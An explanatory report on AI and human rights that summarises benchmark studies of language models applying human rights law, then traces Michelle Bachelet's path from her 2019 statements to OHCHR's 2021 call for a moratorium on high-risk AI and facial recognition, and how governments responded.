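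The pilot covers only the right to water. Each question starts from an invented but realistic situation, such as a slum called Aqualess Heights where the public taps are often dry and private sellers charge several days' wages for unsafe water. One version adds that the government has spent its budget on industrial projects instead of pipes. The model must identify the type of failure or violated obligation, pick the applicable rule, rank several rules by relevance and authority, and propose remedies. The researchers put each question to four models five times, shuffling the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage they scored as correct.

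| Model | Overall | Identify the failure (two question types) | Pick the rule | Rank the rules | Propose remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 57.7 | 54.0 and 71.0 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7 | 52.0 and 67.5 | 71.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.8 | 47.3 and 59.5 | 77.4 | 18.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.9 | 39.4 and 51.9 | 49.4 | 2.5 | 53.1 |

The three larger models were better at picking the right rule than at recognising what had gone wrong. That is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to check its own plans, because knowing the rule only helps if the system notices the violation.

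The scores are too imprecise to support much more than this. Human rights experts gave a passing rating to only 73 per cent of the questions on identifying failures and 63 per cent of those on ranking rules, so some of the models' mistakes may be due to faulty questions. Three scenarios received no expert ratings. The remedy scores are the least trustworthy. A program compared each answer with a reference answer, using a cut-off based on two people's ratings of 40 responses, and those two people agreed on which responses were acceptable barely more often than chance. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

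A language model may know human rights law without applying it consistently. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios with the help of GPT-4.1 in which a government restricts a right, for instance during a natural disaster. They translated these into seven other languages and asked eleven models for their views. Another model rated each answer from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

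Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an older model, varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios. Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority also shifted its answers substantially. A model whose answers change with the language of the question would not be applying a universal standard, although machine translation may account for some of the difference.

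Samway and colleagues also found that models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They treat this as a bias, but it may partly reflect the law the models learned from, since the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights lets states realise those rights progressively. Accepting a limit is not always a mistake, because human rights law permits some restrictions.

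Many people who ask a chatbot for help have rights they cannot use. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* notes that rights affect outcomes only if people know about them and exercise them. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect when someone cannot exercise their rights. They wrote 400 requests for help based on conditions that UN agencies and human rights groups had documented in more than 80 regions. The requests hint at the obstacle without naming it. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa may be useless to her.

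All 15 models scored lower on workable advice than on understanding the person's situation, by 24 per cent on average. The strongest, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored almost as well on workable advice (4.17 out of 5) as on understanding (4.41), but its advice was still often risky. It averaged 3.08 for safety, the highest of any model, and only 2.68 for avoiding punishment by the user's family, employer or community. A language model graded the answers, but Iranmanesh and colleagues found that its grades agreed well with those of people from the regions concerned.

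## From the speech to the 2021 call for a moratorium

On 15 September 2021, almost two years after the New York speech, Bachelet asked states to suspend the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights. She also asked them to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Both requests were far more specific than her 2019 argument that human rights law should govern AI.

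### Bachelet's position in 2019 and 2020

Bachelet returned to AI in her November 2019 statement *Governments need to step up action for human rights in business activities*. She said that welfare and criminal justice systems, health insurers and banks were already using AI, and that in several cases it was intensifying inequalities through "inadvertent, built-in biases". She wanted the AI systems to have human rights safeguards from their inception and throughout their use.

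She added that a process does not become "a human rights-free zone" just because it is digital. Alston had used almost the same phrase that autumn to describe how technology companies operate in practice. Bachelet was describing where the law applies, whether or not anyone enforces it.

The next document, the United Nations' *Question of the realization of economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), is weaker evidence of Bachelet's own views because it was formally the Secretary-General's report. Much of it describes how technology can help. In Ethiopia, for example, satellite data on groundwater helped communities choose where to drill, and 92 per cent of the new boreholes reached water. It also lists risks, including that AI could infer a patient's undisclosed health condition, which might lead an insurer to refuse cover. Bachelet's office later cited the report for several of its own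 recommendations, including public registers of important AI tools and a warning to states not to use systems that nobody can properly audit.

Bachelet had already called for two moratoriums in her 2020 report on protests. She asked states to suspend the use of facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until safeguards were in place, and to stop granting export licences for surveillance technology. Kaye had proposed the halt to exports in a 2019 report to the Human Rights Council, some months before the keynote. Such a halt would keep a company from selling spyware to a foreign police force, but police in the company's own country could still use it.

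### The call of September 2021

The 2021 call went further. It extended the suspension of facial recognition from peaceful assemblies to public spaces in general, and it added a moratorium on all high-risk AI systems. Bachelet's office, known as OHCHR, explained the reasons in a report to the Human Rights Council, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021). It asked states to do four things:

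- Ban AI applications that cannot comply with international human rights law.
- Suspend the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights, "unless and until adequate safeguards" are in place.
- Suspend remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces until the authorities responsible have met a list of conditions.
- Make the legal requirements for using AI stricter as the risk to human rights rises.

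In 2021, Bachelet called for a moratorium only on dangerous AI systems and did not ask anyone to stop AI research. Some of the coverage made the call sound broader. Computer Weekly's headline, *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, could refer to all of AI.

The ban follows fairly directly from existing law. OHCHR pointed out that the three-part test sometimes rules out a measure altogether. Its examples included a law that makes telecommunications companies keep everyone's communications data and a rule that benefit claimants must identify themselves biometrically, with no alternative. By that standard, India's compulsory use of Aadhaar looks hard to defend, although India's Supreme Court had upheld the system. OHCHR also wanted to ban government social scoring of individuals and AI that sorts people on grounds such as race.

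A moratorium needs a further argument because it also stops systems that nobody has yet shown to be unlawful. Bachelet argued in the press release, which Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021) reproduces, that it can take time to assess and address risks, and that "we cannot afford to continue playing catch-up". A moratorium keeps a system switched off until its safeguards are ready, instead of letting a government use it until a victim finds out about it and wins in court. This would help people who cannot sue because they never learn that software has given them a high fraud score.

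According to OHCHR, a court in the Netherlands banned a system for detecting welfare fraud because it infringed the right to privacy. The system let authorities combine records on people's work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and they had aimed it at poor and minority neighbourhoods. The court was right, but as usually happens, it ruled only after the government had started using the system.

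Errors that are corrected late also do more harm in large systems. OHCHR warned that a seemingly small error rate can do great damage when a system covers many people. If a program wrongly flags one claimant in a thousand, an office with 10,000 claimants will accuse about ten innocent people, while a national agency with ten million will accuse about 10,000.

A moratorium can also do harm. One on medical AI, for instance, would keep good diagnostic tools from patients along with bad ones. OHCHR had a partial answer in an analysis that found none of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its risks fit for clinical use. But that finding is a reason to test medical software before hospitals rely on it, and regulators can require testing without suspending a whole category of products.

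The call's greatest weakness is that OHCHR did not define "high risk". It listed sectors that lawmakers should deal with first, including policing, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. The moratorium would stop a large part of the industry if every AI system in those sectors counted as high-risk, but it might stop almost nothing if each government set its own threshold. OHCHR recommended independent oversight but did not say which body should decide whether a system's safeguards were adequate and lift the suspension.

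### Remote biometric recognition

The recommendation on facial recognition is more precise. A biometric system turns a feature such as a face, fingerprint or way of walking into a digital representation and compares it with others in a database to estimate the probability that two representations belong to the same person. "Remote" means the system works at a distance, so police can scan a crowd without stopping anyone.

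OHCHR had several objections. The system may identify the wrong person, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The police can also use it to profile people by ethnicity or gender. Even when it works, it greatly increases a state's ability to track individuals in public, which may deter people from joining demonstrations or meeting whom they like.

Before the suspension could end, the burden would be on the authorities responsible to show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy or discrimination problems. They would also have to carry out five recommendations from Bachelet's 2020 report on protests, including one on due diligence.

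But the conditions on accuracy and discrimination do not answer the objection to tracking, because a more accurate system is better at following a dissident across a city. The privacy condition has to answer it, and that condition could justify anything from a few limits on searches to a permanent ban, depending on how a court applies the proportionality test. OHCHR left room for a permanent ban by asking for a suspension "at least until" the conditions were met, and it welcomed recent efforts to limit or ban real-time recognition.

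OHCHR also criticized software that claims to read emotions from faces. Researchers had found only a weak link between expressions and emotions, and expressions vary between cultures, so such software may be unreliable even with better safeguards. OHCHR warned that police who used it to choose whom to stop, or to judge whether a suspect was lying, risked undermining the rights to privacy, liberty and a fair trial.

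### What changed between 2019 and 2021

Much of the 2021 call was already present in Bachelet's 2019 statements. The table compares the main points.

| Subject | Bachelet in 2019 | Bachelet and OHCHR in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Human rights law, which governments had already endorsed | The same law, with the three-part test applied to AI |
| Regulation | A "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures | Legal requirements that become stricter as the risk rises |
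| Company conduct | Due diligence, and safeguards from inception | Due diligence throughout a system's life, with public results |
| Developers | Criticism of the lack of diversity in Silicon Valley | A recommendation that companies diversify their AI workforce |
| Uses that break the law | A general principle that human rights apply online | An explicit ban, with social scoring as one example |
| Systems without safeguards | A demand that safeguards exist | A suspension of sale and use until they do |

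Bachelet's position becomes more detailed over the first four rows. The ban goes further, but her 2019 argument already gave some grounds for it. If human rights law applies to AI, a use that can never pass the three-part test is already unlawful, and a ban gives officials a clear rule to enforce.

The main change from the 2019 speech was the call for a moratorium on high-risk systems. In the speech, Bachelet had treated safeguards as something companies should add to their products, so a company could comply while selling and improving a risky system. In 2021 she wanted states to keep dangerous products off the market until the safeguards existed.

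### Whether the speech foreshadowed the call

The speech foreshadowed the reasoning of the 2021 call better than its main remedy, a moratorium. Neither a ban nor a moratorium appears in the passages Social Watch quotes from the speech.

Even the continuity in reasoning is partly due to the Human Rights Council. Cocito and De Hert, in *United Nations*, date the resolution that requested the 2021 report to 26 September 2019, three weeks before the speech. The Council asked Bachelet to hold an expert seminar on how AI might affect privacy "without proper safeguards" and to write a report on the subject, so her office would have had to publish one even if she had never spoken in New York. The seminar took place online in May 2020, and the office postponed the report from the Council's 45th session to its 48th. The report was the third in a series on digital privacy that began in 2014.

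The Council had asked for an analysis and left the recommendations to Bachelet, so its request does not explain the moratorium. In her 2020 report on protests, she had already called for a moratorium on facial recognition at assemblies. Other ideas came from outside her office. Kaye had already proposed the moratorium on surveillance exports. In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft AI Act, which tied legal duties to risk and restricted real-time biometric identification. OHCHR cited the draft on both points, and cited the EU's data protection authorities in support of banning AI that sorts people on discriminatory grounds.

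Bachelet seems to have held a settled view about which law should apply, and the Council seems to have given her office a reason to work out the details for AI. By 2021, the office could also draw on its own report on protests and on specific measures from European regulators and UN experts. The speech was an early public statement of Bachelet's view, but there is little sign that it caused the call for a moratorium.

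### What governments did with the proposals

The UN Human Rights Council did not adopt the moratorium in resolution 48/4, which came from the session that received the report. The Council welcomed the office's work on digital privacy and noted its reports "with interest", a phrase that commits nobody to their recommendations. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network that campaigns on internet rights, was pleased that the resolution mentioned racial discrimination by AI and biometric systems. But it urged the Council to "go further" by backing a global moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

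In April 2022 Bachelet called for journalists and civil society groups to have access to online spaces free from surveillance and censorship. In September 2022, just after her four-year term ended, her former office presented another report, which according to the Geneva Internet Platform covered the abuse of spyware by public authorities, the importance of encryption and the widespread monitoring of public spaces.

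The European Union came closest to what Bachelet had asked for. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places but, unlike the moratorium she proposed, makes exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

For other high-risk systems, the Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight, consistent with Bachelet's view that greater risk calls for stricter rules. The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, companies may sell these systems, subject to other laws such as those on data protection. Under Bachelet's proposal, companies could not have sold them until the safeguards were in place.

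The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, included the idea of a moratorium in its 2024 convention on AI. Each state that joins must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Bachelet had no power to impose a legal duty like this, but it only requires states to make an assessment. A government that sees no problem with its facial recognition cameras can comply and keep using them.

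UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. They promised to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, which is close to what Bachelet had said in November 2019. The compact is not binding and contains no moratorium on high-risk AI, but it led to an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments on how to regulate it. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Loreto Bravo, la experta en IA que expondrá ante la ONU* that the panel was to present its preliminary findings in Geneva in July 2026. Bravo, a Chilean computer scientist on the panel, warned that regulation was moving more slowly than the technology.

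Türk has kept the language of human rights but applies it to graver dangers. Cooperativa's *La ONU advierte que todos los derechos humanos "están en riesgo"* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, was accelerating wars and could lead to the launch of weapons of mass destruction. 24 Horas' *Todos los derechos humanos están en riesgo* (2026) reports that the rights he named as at risk included those to life, food, privacy, health and security. The 2021 report focused on privacy and discrimination. The moratorium it called for would be harder to apply to the dangers Türk described, since a government at war is unlikely to suspend a weapon it thinks its enemy will keep.

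### Bachelet's return to the subject in 2026

Chile, Brazil and Mexico nominated Bachelet for UN Secretary-General on 2 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, but Chile withdrew its support on 25 March. Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said on her candidacy page that the UN should use AI, among other technologies, to advance sustainable development and human rights.

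Bachelet was more critical in an interview with Alexander Heffner, a host on the American public broadcaster PBS. Heffner described it in *Carta a la directora* (2026), a letter to the Chilean magazine The Clinic in support of her candidacy. She told him that developers should ask how a technology might affect human rights before they build it, and that Silicon Valley was not doing so. Her advice to developers had hardly changed since November 2019. By Heffner's account, she also wanted governments to do more to prevent AI from displacing and subjugating workers. However, his letter is partisan, and he did not report whether she still wanted a moratorium.

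The letter appeared on 16 September. Bachelet withdrew from the race three days later, a few weeks after news of a poll that put her second to last of eight candidates, according to Teletica's *Bachelet renuncia a candidatura a secretaria general de la ONU* (2026).
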